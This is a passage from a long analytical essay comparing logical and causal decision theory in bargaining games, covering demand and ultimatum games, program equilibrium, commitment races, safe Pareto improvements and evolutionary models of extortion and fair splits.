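Yudkowsky treats a robot that demands $9 differently from a field with a poor harvest because the field yields the same grain whatever the farmer's policy. But if agents always gave in to simple programs that demanded $9, other agents would turn themselves into such programs. To prevent this, an agent should give in to the robot at most 55% of the time, which leaves the robot with no more than $4.95 on average.

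Suppose an agent can't tell natural rocks from built ones. Some of its opponents are natural $9 rocks, and the rest will turn themselves into $9 rocks if that earns them more, and otherwise name $5. Always giving in to rocks earns the agent $1 from every opponent. Giving in 55% of the time earns an average of $0.55 from each natural rock and $5 from everyone else. Random refusal is better unless about 90% or more of opponents are natural rocks.

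A commenter on Samin's post argued that any sensible driver would swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards the car, or an animal too simple to reason about drivers. Agents therefore have an incentive to look like boulders or animals, or to send someone with no authority to negotiate, as companies do with customer service staff. The reply was that an LDT agent swerves unless swerving would bring more boulders its way.

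This answer makes the word "natural" slightly misleading, because natural selection can produce such demands without a designer. Imagine a person who was born too stubborn to accept less than $9. If giving in helped stubborn people to prosper and have children, there would be more of them in later generations. So before treating the demand like a poor harvest, an LDT agent should consider whether a policy of giving in would produce more such demands, even though nobody designed this person to win bargains.

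### Three replies

One defence of LDT is that the rock game is unfair in Yudkowsky's sense, because an LDT opponent that names $1 against a natural rock but not against an identical manufactured one is responding to the rock's origin as well as its behaviour.

The defence works for an agent that distinguishes rocks by origin. It doesn't help an agent that gives in to anything that names $9, because that agent responds only to behaviour. It also doesn't help an agent that refuses natural rocks, because playing against a rock is a fair problem. And the defence would leave bargains between LDT agents outside any proof that LDT is best for fair problems. The rock post adds that the proof can be repeated for any class of problems, if an agent counts as allowable only when playing against it is a problem in that class.

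Other commenters replied that the real player is whoever sent the rock. If nobody sent it, the rock hasn't won anything, because it has no use for $9. If somebody sent it, the LDT agent is bargaining with the sender, so it should refuse. This is a good answer to manufactured rocks, provided that the LDT agent can find out where they came from. Finding that out is as hard as identifying a CDT agent's successor. The reply is less convincing when applied to the person born stubborn, because that person wants the money and gets it.

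Even so, the proof offers little advice to anyone choosing how to bargain, because only those who never made that choice can get $9. As one commenter noted, people who built a $9 rock to play for them would get slightly less than $5 from an LDT agent, since they would have built it to win.

Another reply is that random refusal already solves the problem, because a rock that gets its way only 55% of the time averages less than $5, which is no better than an LDT agent would do in its place. But if the LDT agent also refuses natural rocks at this rate, it averages 55 cents against them instead of $1, so the other half of the proof applies to it. Samin's post recommends responding to a stone's actions and ignoring what is inside it. The later answer, that an LDT agent should avoid natural boulders, gives up that simplicity for the extra 45 cents.

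### Why share with one opponent and not another

An LDT agent that followed this proposal would divide the money equally with another LDT agent but still take $9 from a CDT agent. This is consistent if fairness is only a strategy and not something the agent owes its opponents. The agent demands whatever pays best in each case. A CDT Proposer always meets a demand for $9, so the demand earns $9. Against a Proposer that gives in at most 55% of the time, the same demand earns less than $5 on average.

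A Responder that considered $9 its fair share could put 1 in place of 5 in the formula, so that the Proposer never expected to keep more than $1. It would then accept an offer of $5 only about 20% of the time, and a CDT Proposer would offer it $9. The rule enforces whatever split the Responder considers fair, including the bully's. Starting from $5 is better than starting from $9 only because the other player is willing to refuse.

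Yudkowsky claims that agents can't gain by setting their fair share higher than others think it is. That holds among agents that refuse unfair terms, but not against a CDT agent, which doesn't refuse them. The $5 split is therefore closer to a truce than to a fair division, because it depends on each agent being able to make the other's greed unprofitable.

A commenter on *A case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* was uneasy about treating fairness only as a strategy. If Alice alone decides how to divide something and Bob can't punish her, it still seemed to the commenter that she should consider what is fair to him, which would make fairness one of her values. The commenter hesitated because Alice might then also have to act for the benefit of random aliens. An LDT agent that valued fairness in itself would have a reason to leave a CDT agent more than $1, so it would no longer follow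 that the LDT agent takes nearly everything.

Valuing fairness would also help a CDT Responder. *Dignity and the Value of Rejecting* models a Kantian agent who gets a larger share of a single ultimatum game because she will reject insulting offers, a benefit that a Hobbesian would also like. A CDT agent could get a larger share in the same way without changing its decision theory. If it would rather have nothing than accept less than $4, refusing a $1 offer has the best consequences by its own values, and a Proposer that reads its code will offer $4.

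## Who decides first when each can read the other

The LDT agent's $9 depends on the CDT agent treating the LDT agent's policy as given. In effect the LDT agent moves first, even if both decide at the same time, and critics ask why it should when each can read the other. Game theorists have proved many theorems about programs that read each other, but these don't determine which agent moves first.

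### Program equilibrium

In a program game, a pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same. This definition, given in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), is Nash equilibrium applied to the choice of programs. The rules must also cover programs that never finish. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) either rules them out or gives them a default move, such as defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

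Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004 and proved a folk theorem for it, which is what game theorists call a result about which outcomes an equilibrium allows. A player's guaranteed payoff is the most that player can be sure of getting, whatever the other does. As *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) summarises the theorem, any play that gives both players at least their guaranteed payoffs can be an equilibrium, even if they meet only once. Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to correlated play, such as tossing a shared coin to decide who gets the larger share.

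In the demand game, each player's guaranteed payoff is $1. A player who names $1 always gets it, because the other can't name more than $9. No demand guarantees more, because the other player might name $9. All nine ways of dividing the full $10 therefore meet the theorem's condition. So do wasteful outcomes, such as both players naming $2 and leaving $6 unclaimed.

### A program for $5 and a program for $9

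Suppose that both players submit the same text, which compares itself with the other program. The table gives two versions.

| | Equal split | $9 for player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| If the other program is an exact copy | Name $5 | Name $9 as player 1, $1 as player 2 |
| If it is anything else | Name $9 | Name $9 |
| Most a player can get by switching to another program | $1 | $1 |

In the equal-split version, a player who switches gives up $5 to get at most $1. In the other version, player 1 would give up $9 by switching, and player 2 gets $1 either way. Neither player gains by switching in either version, so both are program equilibria. If the players exchange roles in the second version, player 2 gets the $9.

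The ultimatum game works the same way. "Offer $9" and "refuse anything below $9" form an equilibrium, as do "offer $5" and "refuse anything below $5", and "offer $1" and "accept everything". A CDT Responder that decides after seeing the offer will accept a dollar, but a program it submitted earlier can refuse one.

The ability to read code doesn't by itself produce the LDT result, which is only one of many equilibria. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, see this as a general limit on folk theorems. To agree on one outcome, players may first have to agree on what would happen without an agreement, and each may expect to get their own way.

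### Causal reasoning is enough

Checking whether a pair of programs is an equilibrium involves changing one player's program while holding the other's fixed, and CDT evaluates acts in the same way. A CDT player facing the equal-split program can see that submitting a copy of it will cause it to name $5 and that submitting anything else will cause it to name $9, so the player submits a copy.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that cooperation between programs does not require LDT. A causal decision theorist will defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if it can only choose between cooperating and defecting. But if it can submit a program whose move depends on what the other program does, it can cooperate for ordinary causal reasons.

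DiGiovanni cites an Arbital page as an example of the mistake. The page describes a pure CDT agent that defects against FairBot because it can't change what FairBot has already played. The two descriptions are compatible, because Arbital's agent chooses a move after FairBot has acted, whereas DiGiovanni's chooses a program before the other program reads it.

Defenders of LDT can fairly reply that their $9 result is about a CDT agent whose reasoning is the program the other agent reads. The theorems don't refute that result, but they do show that the CDT agent has no handicap when both sides choose programs at the same time. If one side chooses earlier, the outcome depends on who had studied whom, as it does with successors.

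### Programs that look at behaviour

A program that checks for exact copies of itself will reject one that differs only by a blank line, so much of the later research is a search for programs that respond to what an opponent does, regardless of how its code is written.

FairBot is one such program, but it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which it could safely exploit. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) introduced PrudentBot, which defects against that program but cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. No opponent can exploit PrudentBot either.

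In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) specified the exact proof system used by programs with limited proof searches and checked their results in Lean. They also settled an open problem about two programs with opposite defaults. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

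Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code produces CupodBot's code. The same swap turns any proof in the system into another valid proof of equal length, so the two programs must make opposite moves against each other. Because DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it defects, and CupodBot cooperates and gets the worst payoff.

They also prove that if two moves form a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game, two programs that simply make those moves form a program equilibrium, no matter how much the programs can learn about each other. The demand game has nine such pairs of moves, one for each split of the full $10. Greater transparency can add equilibria, such as both players naming $2, but it can't remove any of the nine.

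In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased cooperation. But the two players in that game have only one way to cooperate, so they don't have to settle who gets the larger share.

The other main approach is simulation. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) developed a method in which a program simulates its opponent but occasionally acts without running the simulation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, examines how much such programs can achieve. These programs are less brittle than copy-checkers because they respond identically to any two opponents that behave the same way. But Oesterheld's original method achieves much less than Tennenholtz's theorem allows, even with two players. With three, each simulation runs two other programs, so the number of simulations nearly doubles at every level.

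In an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld says the goal of this research is good equilibria, usually meaning ones where no alternative is better for everybody. All nine splits of the $10 are good in this sense.

### Commitment races

If many splits are possible, each player wants to make a demand that the other takes as given. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this can push agents to commit too early. The argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards, because they give in to any credible threat. If two of them played Chicken, each would try to be the first to throw out the steering wheel.

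Which agent decides "first" depends on what each knows about the other when it commits, not on clock time. Each agent learns about the other by thinking, and it gives way to whatever commitments it has learned of by the time it chooses. An agent can therefore gain by committing before it thinks about the other. One way to do this is to become updateless early, which amounts to making many commitments at once.

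Both agents would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each has a reason to commit sooner, which can be dangerous. As a small child, one of Kokotajlo's friends used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and she was lucky that she couldn't commit to carrying out the threat.

Commitments can also clash when both agents mean to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two agents that each resolve to punish bullying. One counts as bullying any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of their maximum possible gain.

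In the plain $10 game, both solutions give $5 each. But suppose the players can divide the money to the cent and player 1 has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution is still $5 each. Player 1 can now gain at most $5 and player 2 at most $10, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives player 1 $3.33 and player 2 $6.67. If each player insists on what it considers fair, and for player 1 that is $5 while for player 2 it is $6.67, both get nothing.

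### Yudkowsky's reply and Wei Dai's doubt

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an apparently committed opponent. A sane agent would accept an unfair demand just rarely enough to make it unprofitable, and committing to the demand earlier wouldn't change that.

Yudkowsky developed timeless decision theory because he suspected that two fully rational agents who know each other well must be able to avoid mutual defection. He recommended the same suspicion towards any argument that whoever commits first, in the logical sense, gets $9. That conclusion looks especially odd because an agent that thinks less can commit sooner, so the weaker reasoner would win.

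Another participant in these debates gave a reason for an agent to stand firm even after learning that its opponent has committed. The agent may be a simulation that the opponent is running to decide whether to commit. If the simulated agent refuses, the real opponent may never make the demand.

Kokotajlo mostly agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would cope, but wasn't confident that the agents people actually build would reason this way. Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and still didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's description of what he would do in one game into a general decision theory, even an informal one. Wei Dai thought it just as plausible that clever agents would keep trying to win the races.

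Yudkowsky acknowledged a structural problem he couldn't resolve. He had been describing properties a solution should have, and did not claim to have derived one. The claim that committing early brings no advantage is therefore a requirement he places on a future theory, and defenders of LDT can't yet cite it as a result.

### When the other side reasons in the same way

DiGiovanni considers two ways the fair policy could work as well as Yudkowsky expects. Either nearly all capable bargainers adopt it, or opponents choose their own policies in response to it.

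DiGiovanni doubts that opponents will reliably adjust their demands to the fair agent's policy. The fair agent refuses to let the other side's demand determine its policy, because that would leave it open to exploitation. By the same reasoning, an exploiter can refuse to let the fair agent's policy determine its demand. An agent that thinks "they have committed, so I should ask only for what is compatible with that" benefits whoever has committed, whether to $5 or to $9.

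DiGiovanni also does not expect nearly everyone to adopt the same policy. Two agents can accept the same decision theory and still model a bargain differently, notice different evidence about each other, or take different shortcuts in their calculations. In that case, one agent's choice of the fair policy is weak evidence that the other will choose it too.

Two updateless agents can fail in the demand game when both must commit before seeing what the other has done. Suppose each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will commit to naming $5, and a 60% chance that it will make no commitment and name whatever is left. Committing to $5 earns $5 in either case. Committing to $9 earns 0.6 × $9, or $5.40 on average. Both therefore commit to $9 and get nothing.

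Neither agent made an error given its starting beliefs. If each had believed there was more than a 4/9 chance (about 44%) that the other had committed to $5, both would have named $5. A policy of refusing unfair demands couldn't have deterred either of them, because neither looked at the other's policy before choosing.

### The missing no-blackmail result

Yudkowsky's reply is not part of the LDT formula. In Arbital's nuclear prisoner's dilemma, an LDT agent that moves second can extract $3 from a CDT agent by threatening to press the button. Arbital then describes a cleverer first player that simulates the LDT agent's choice of policy and presses the button unless that policy is to cooperate whatever happens.

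The LDT agent searches its policies as before, but every policy except unconditional cooperation now costs it $100. Unconditional cooperation lets the clever player defect and take $3, which leaves the LDT agent with $0. That is better than losing $100, so under the formula it should surrender.

This is the same search that wins $9 from a CDT agent. The LDT formula takes as given how the opponent will react to each policy, so an opponent that reacts in the right way can make surrender the best policy. Just as a CDT agent gives in to a policy it can't influence, an LDT agent following the formula gives in to a rule for reacting to policies that it can't influence, so in both cases the opponent wins by choosing one step further back than the agent does.

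According to Arbital, giving in here goes against the spirit of LDT, and a prudent agent should accept deals that help both sides and ignore threats that would hurt both, or at least defy them often enough that making them isn't worthwhile. Arbital calls this a no-blackmail equilibrium and lists deriving it as an open problem. LDT researchers have derived Nash equilibrium play from agents that simply maximise expected utility while modelling each other. That is a real achievement, but it doesn't rule out the $9 split, which is also a Nash equilibrium.

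### What updatelessness leaves open

In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky objected to the idea that updateless agents fear information. They can learn anything they like, because they react to each fact as their past selves would have wanted. Knowledge can hurt such an agent only if somebody accepts a loss to punish it specifically for having learned something.

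Soto, who wrote the post, agreed with this description but thought it left the problem unsolved. An updateless agent still has to decide in advance how much its future actions should depend on what it learns about others. If they depend on it heavily, the agent can adapt to a stubborn opponent, but opponents can also exploit it. Reducing that dependence makes the agent harder to exploit but may lead to conflict with another agent like itself. Soto sees no rule for making this choice that works for every set of initial beliefs, so agents with different beliefs may adopt incompatible policies.

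One commenter proposed a compromise in which an agent is updateless about observations but always updates on the results of its own calculations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, so it wouldn't rush to commit before it had thought about its opponent. Soto answered that the compromise works if everyone adopts it, but that an agent that doesn't can still exploit those who update on what they work out about that agent.

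Updatelessness does prevent some mistakes. An agent might commit to one idea of fairness only because it hadn't thought of another. DiGiovanni grants that a suitably open-minded form of updatelessness would correct this, since the agent could do what a wiser version of its past self would have chosen. But that wiser self may still have wanted to make a high demand without looking at the other side's demand.

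### Whether greater intelligence would solve it

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that superintelligent agents needn't hurry. Each can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before it looks at the other's commitment. To stop a small disagreement from becoming a disaster, each also commits to a graduated punishment.

In the post's example, two agents divide a pie and each claims 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, because 49 − 0.5 × (51 − 47) = 47.

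The scheme penalizes larger disagreements much more heavily. If both agents claim d% and apply the same rule, each ends up with 200 − 3d percent. Claims of 60% leave them with 20% each, and claims of two thirds leave them with nothing. The agents must therefore already have similar ideas about who should get what.

Within days, the post's author found a more basic flaw. An agent could make an exception in its policy for any opponent that bound itself before realising that the agent would yield. The exception seems harmless, since it covers only opponents that it didn't influence. But if agents include it, an opponent that binds itself in ignorance wins, and the race may start again. Son-of-CDT makes much the same exception, since it gives in to demands that its own code couldn't have affected. The author still thought that the punishment scheme might keep small overlaps from escalating, but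 no longer considered the whole problem easy.

Soto gives a general reason not to assume that intelligence will be enough to secure cooperation. As a Go player improves, it finds humans easier to beat but not copies of itself. Smarter bargainers will find better ways to cooperate and better ways to take a little more than their share, and nobody has shown which will improve faster.

### Making a clash less costly

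Some researchers have tried to reduce the damage when both sides insist on the larger share, without settling who should get it. In 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with.

The agenda describes two AI systems, each able to build a successor that will always demand 60% of a resource. Because each system takes time to verify what the other has built, both may build such successors before either learns that the other has done so. In the $10 game, both successors demand $6 and both sides get nothing. A builder could tell its successor to back down if the demands conflict, but an opponent that read this instruction would demand more.

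Suppose instead that each successor has an extra clause under which each takes $5 if their demands clash and both programs contain the clause. The clause is a safe Pareto improvement for these successors because it changes nothing when the demands are compatible and gives each $5 instead of nothing when both demand $6.

The clause can lead builders to demand more if they know about it before they choose their demands. Suppose each can choose between $4 and $6. Without the clause, naming $6 is better only if the chance that the other builder also names $6 is below one third. With it, naming $6 earns at least $5, so nobody would name $4. A builder may therefore refuse to include the clause for fear that the other side will ask for more. DiGiovanni raises the same worry about Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal for agents with different ideas of fairness.

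One answer is to improve every outcome in a way that leaves the temptations unchanged. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, use "token games", in which the players merely announce moves, having committed beforehand to what they will really do after each pair of announcements. Their 2026 paper adds payments between players and applies the method to a version of Chicken:

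| Announced moves | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | −9 each | −2 each |
| One goes straight, one swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The extra value comes from an outcome worth 8 in total that player 2 would normally never choose, because player 1 would get all of it. Under the agreement, they use that outcome and player 1 gives part of the 8 to player 2. Both before and after the agreement, going straight is the better choice if the other player's chance of going straight is below one sixth, so the players have no new reason to be aggressive.

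This version doesn't work for the $10 game. Splits of $6 to $4 and $4 to $6 already use all the money, so the two players can't make an agreement that improves either split for both of them. Improving only the outcome where their demands clash would change their incentives. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that selling a contract to an outsider can help in almost any game where the total payoff varies.

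For example, an outsider might pay the two sides $1 each in advance for the right to collect the whole $10 if their successors' demands clash. The successors still announce $6 or $4. If both announce $6, the two sides claim the $10 together and hand it over, so each is left with $1 instead of nothing. Otherwise, each side gets $1 more than it would have had. The outsider breaks even if the chance of a clash is 20%. As before, announcing $6 is better only if the chance that the other successor also announces $6 is below one third.

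None of this determines who gets $6 and who gets $4, which is deliberate because the agents can accept such an improvement without agreeing on what is fair. They may still disagree about which improvement to adopt, and the Center on Long-Term Risk lists as an open question the conditions under which each would want to take part. An agent that has won the race to commit keeps its advantage.

### What would settle the question

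Defenders of LDT need a theorem about two agents that read each other's source code, and it can't assume that either agent's policy comes first. The theorem would have to start from a general rule for making choices, because a rule written specially for bargaining would only restate Yudkowsky's advice. It would then have to show that agents following the general rule reach a deal with each other even if their ideas of fairness differ slightly. It would also have to show that no opponent profits by threatening them, including one that reacts to their choice of policy, and that they still get $9 from a CDT player that could have submitted a program at the same time.

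The last requirement looks the hardest to meet. A CDT player that submits the equal-split program is already in equilibrium with an opponent that submits a copy, so the theorem would have to show why an LDT opponent could count on something better. The theorem also can't cover every opponent, because the $9 rock shows that no agent does best against all of them. But if it covers only opponents that respond to the LDT agent's policy, it assumes the order of decision that critics dispute.

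Critics could also settle the matter by proving that any general rule that lets its followers cooperate also leaves them open to extortion by an opponent that had no head start and chose its policy in order to win. The $9 rock doesn't prove this because it never chose anything, and Arbital's clever player defeats only the current formula.

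## Whether bullying and refusing pay in a mixed population

An LDT agent that can take $9 from a CDT agent will also meet stubborn agents, other LDT agents and agents it can't identify. A policy that wins against one type may lose money overall. The fable *Funk-tunul's Legacy* contains a small model of such a population but leaves the algebra unfinished.

### Causal agents and 9-demanders

In the model, agents meet at random and play the demand game. Types that earn more than average leave more descendants, who play the same way. At first there are only causal agents, who demand $5 when they meet each other. Then some 9-demanders arrive, who always demand $9. A causal agent who meets a 9-demander demands $1, because it would get nothing if it demanded more. When two 9-demanders meet, both get nothing.

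Let p be the share of causal agents. They average 5p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, while the 9-demanders average 9p. The first 9-demanders earn nearly $9 each and multiply quickly, but as they spread they meet each other more often and earn nothing when they do. Their share stops growing when 1 + 4p = 9p, which gives p = 1/5. At that point four fifths of the population are 9-demanders, and both types average $1.80, down from the $5 that everyone earned when all agents were causal.

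Funk-tunul is born a causal agent but starts telling other causal agents that she will name $9. They give way, and she still names $1 against 9-demanders. She averages 0.2 × $9 + 0.8 × $1 = $2.60, which is 44% more than anyone else. If she also defied the 9-demanders, she would average $1.80, the same as everyone else. The first logical agent therefore gains by bullying causal agents but would lose that gain by defying 9-demanders.

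Her descendants, the logical agents in the story, name $5 when they bargain with each other. The table shows what each type earns in each kind of meeting.

| Type | Meets a causal agent | Meets a logical agent | Meets a 9-demander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | $5 | $1 | $1 |
| Logical, yielding to 9-demanders | $9 | $5 | $1 |
| Logical, defying 9-demanders | $9 | $5 | $0 |
| 9-demander | $9 | $9 if logical agents yield, $0 if they defy | $0 |

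### When defiance starts to pay

Let p be the share of causal agents, q the share of logical agents and r the share of 9-demanders. Logical agents average 9p + 5q + r if they yield and 9p + 5q if they defy, so defiance lowers their average by r whatever the mix. The story depends on defiance becoming the better policy as logical agents grow more common, but its author admitted in a comment that the key sentence was hand-waving, because the chosen assumptions didn't give that result. The story avoids this problem with the assumption that logical agents could arrange to meet each other more often.

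A commenter pointed out that random meetings are enough if the logical agents want their lineage to outgrow the 9-demanders. What matters then is the ratio between the two types' earnings, and defiance lowers what the 9-demanders earn from 9p + 9q to 9p. Defiance gives the better ratio when

(9p + 5q) / 9p > (9p + 5q + r) / (9p + 9q)

which simplifies to q(9p + 5q) > pr. If causal agents are 20% of the population, this holds once logical agents exceed about 7%. The table gives an example on each side of that threshold.

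| Share of logical agents | Their policy | They earn | 9-demanders earn | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yield | $2.80 | $2.25 | 1.24 |
| 5% | Defy | $2.05 | $1.80 | 1.14 |
| 10% | Yield | $3.00 | $2.70 | 1.11 |
| 10% | Defy | $2.30 | $1.80 | 1.28 |

If logical agents always yield, they earn 4(p + q) more than causal agents and eventually replace them. The logical agents then face the 9-demanders just as the causal agents did, and the population settles at one fifth logical agents and four fifths 9-demanders, with everyone again earning $1.80. If the logical agents instead switch to defiance at 7%, the 9-demanders die out, followed by the causal agents, and the logical agents end up with $5 each.

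Defiance is open to free riding, though. While 9-demanders remain, a variant that passes for a logical agent but yields to them earns r more than the logical agents that defy them. Logical agents can keep defying 9-demanders only if they can detect such variants or all run the same code.

### Causal agents with the same aim

Another objection in the comments was that causal agents would act the same way if they had the same goals. The model supports this objection. An agent that yields to a 9-demander causes its own type to gain $1 and the 9-demanders to gain $9. This improves the ratio for its own type only if that type's total earnings are less than a ninth of the 9-demanders' total. For the logical agents, this test gives exactly the condition derived above, even though it is based only on the effects of a single choice.

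Causal agents who cared about their lineage would have defied the 9-demanders from the beginning. Even when causal agents are one fifth of the population and 9-demanders are four fifths, the causal agents' total earnings are a quarter of the 9-demanders' total, well above the ninth they get by giving in. The invasion would have failed, because 9-demanders earn nothing from agents who defy them.

In the story, the causal agents care about their own payoffs and the logical agents care about their lineage. If both had the same aim, they would treat 9-demanders alike. Agents who want money for themselves would yield, and agents who want their lineage to prevail would refuse once they were numerous enough. A causal agent can also announce that it will name $9, as Funk-tunul did. The model shows that bullying and refusing can both pay, but not that either requires LDT.

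### Stubborn and responsive bargainers

One commenter suggested that causal agents commit to always demanding $5. These 5-demanders would earn $5 from each other and from causal agents, and nothing from 9-demanders. If causal agents are 20% of the population, 5-demanders out-earn 9-demanders once they make up more than 16%. But they never out-earn the remaining causal agents while any 9-demanders are left, because causal agents also collect $1 from each 9-demander. If every causal agent made the commitment, the 9-demanders would earn nothing and die out, but each agent would do better by leaving the commitment to others.

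*The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) studies this kind of population. Some agents are obstinate and make the same demand of everyone. Others recognise the opponent's strategy and adapt to it, taking whatever an obstinate agent leaves and splitting equally with each other, as the fable's causal agents do. Ellingsen found that when the size of the pie is certain, evolution favours obstinate agents who insist on at least half, and the only outcome is an equal split.

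Dawid and Dermietzel (2004) explain in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* that the stable populations in Ellingsen's model consist of a majority of agents who always demand half and a minority of responsive agents. The majority matters because an invader who demands the whole pie can collect only from responsive agents. When responsive agents are less than half of the population, the invader averages less than half the pie.

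The fable's population settles at an average of $1.80 instead because nobody demands more than $9. If agents could demand $9.99, the causal agents would shrink to 0.2% of the population and everyone would average about 2 cents. The more the greedy agents demand, the fewer 5-demanders there need to be for them to out-earn the greedy agents. They would need to exceed 16% of the population when the highest demand is $9, but only about 0.2% when it is $9.99. Causal agents would still earn slightly more than either.

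Ellingsen's result weakens when the environment is noisy enough. Responsive agents then survive alongside greedy obstinate ones, and some bargains end in conflict.

Dawid and Dermietzel found that the equal split can also collapse when the pie is fixed. They simulated 100 agents that copied successful strategies and occasionally switched at random over 50,000 periods. The equal split quickly took hold and lasted when every agent was obstinate, but it repeatedly broke down when they added responsive agents.

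1. Responsive agents replace some of the agents who demand half. Nothing prevents this, because both kinds earn the same while everyone splits equally.
2. A few agents switch at random to demanding everything. They prosper at the expense of the responsive agents and spread.
3. The responsive agents and the agents who demand half both die out. Nearly everyone left demands too much, and average payoffs fall close to zero.
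4. The population eventually finds its way back to the equal split.

In one run, a breakdown lasted almost 10,000 periods. Averaged over whole runs, demands differed from an equal split by about 7% to more than 40%, depending on how agents updated their strategies. Breakdowns were shorter when agents could observe more of the others before choosing whom to copy.

These simulations support part of the case against CDT, because agents who always give in attract bullies and everyone does worse. But the agents who hold the bullies off demand half every time, without reading other agents' source code or predicting what they will do.

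Neither study includes an agent like Funk-tunul, who demands $9 from responsive agents and $5 from agents who demand half. In one of Ellingsen's stable populations, she would earn $5 plus $4 times the share of responsive agents, more than anyone else. Her descendants would multiply until no responsive agents were left to bully, and would then earn $5 each like everyone else.

Evolutionary models of the ultimatum game also find that refusal can last without LDT. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) argue that Responders learn less reliably than Proposers because they have less to lose. A Responder who refuses $1 loses only that $1, while the Proposer loses $9. Refusals can therefore persist long enough for Proposers to learn to offer more. *Evolutionary Models of the Ultimatum Game* (van Schoor, 2025) reports that existing models have stable outcomes in which Proposers make fairly equal offers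 and Responders refuse low ones.

### Extortion in repeated games

Press and Dyson found extortion strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that hold one player's gains over mutual defection to a fixed multiple of the other's. The usual payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. With these payoffs, if player X sets the multiple at three and player Y responds by always cooperating, X averages 3.73 a round, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation, and Y averages 1.91, which is still more than the 1 from mutual defection.

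Press and Dyson also simulated an opponent that adjusted its play to raise its own score without considering that X might relent. In every run, the opponent drifted towards full cooperation, and X got the highest score its strategy allowed.

A strategy that does well against one opponent may not spread through a population. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, point out that successful extortioners soon meet other extortioners, and each then gets only the mutual-defection payoff of 1. They also tested a related strategy that holds every opponent to an average payoff of 2. It beats Pavlov, a strategy that repeats a move that worked and changes one that didn't, in every match, averaging about 2.45. But Pavlov averages 3 against itself and the related strategy gets only 2 against itself, so Pavlov drives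 it to extinction in a mixed population.

Adami and Hintze then let the coercive agents recognise one another and cooperate among themselves. If the coercive agents start as more than 20% of the population, they can drive out agents that always defect. Funk-tunul's descendants behave in much the same way, and the result shows how much those descendants depend on recognising their own kind. Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be short-lived, because opponents will evolve ways to defeat the recognition. Full access to source code would make the recognition harder to defeat.

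Extortion lasts longer when extortioners never play each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) found in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* that it fails in a single population unless the population is very small, about ten players or fewer with their settings. They then simulated two separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes living inside them, whose members played only against the other population. When the microbes evolved faster, the hosts learned to extort them and took more than 90% of the gains from cooperation. The microbes did better at first, but because they adapted so readily, extorting them became profitable for the hosts.

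That is the closest biological parallel to an LDT agent bargaining with a CDT agent, because one side holds to its policy and the other finds the best reply. It suggests that LDT agents gain most from bullying when they bargain mainly with CDT agents and seldom with other bullies.

People can also give in to extortion. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, human subjects played against computer programs. When the games were long enough and the subjects knew they were facing a computer, extortionate programs scored higher than generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. The subjects may have cooperated because they did not expect a computer to relent, as one would predict from Press and Dyson's argument.

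### Functional decision theory in an evolving population

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, tested FDT itself in three games, none of which involves bargaining over a sum. The first is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. The population starts with equal numbers of unconditional defectors, unconditional cooperators and FDT agents. Topper treats the defectors as CDT agents because CDT recommends defecting in this game whatever the opponent does.

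Before moving, each agent receives a signal of its opponent's type that is right 90% of the time. The FDT agents cooperate if the signal indicates another FDT agent and defect otherwise. In the first generation they average 6.8, compared with 6.1 for the CDT agents and 3.1 for the cooperators. In a simulation with 10,000 agents, the FDT agents took over the population.

The FDT agents also took over from a small minority, as long as random mutations kept adding new ones. When Topper turned mutation off, the CDT agents kept their majority of about nine to one. When the signal was at most 60% accurate, the FDT agents always defected and did no better than the CDT agents. They began to win at about 65% accuracy.

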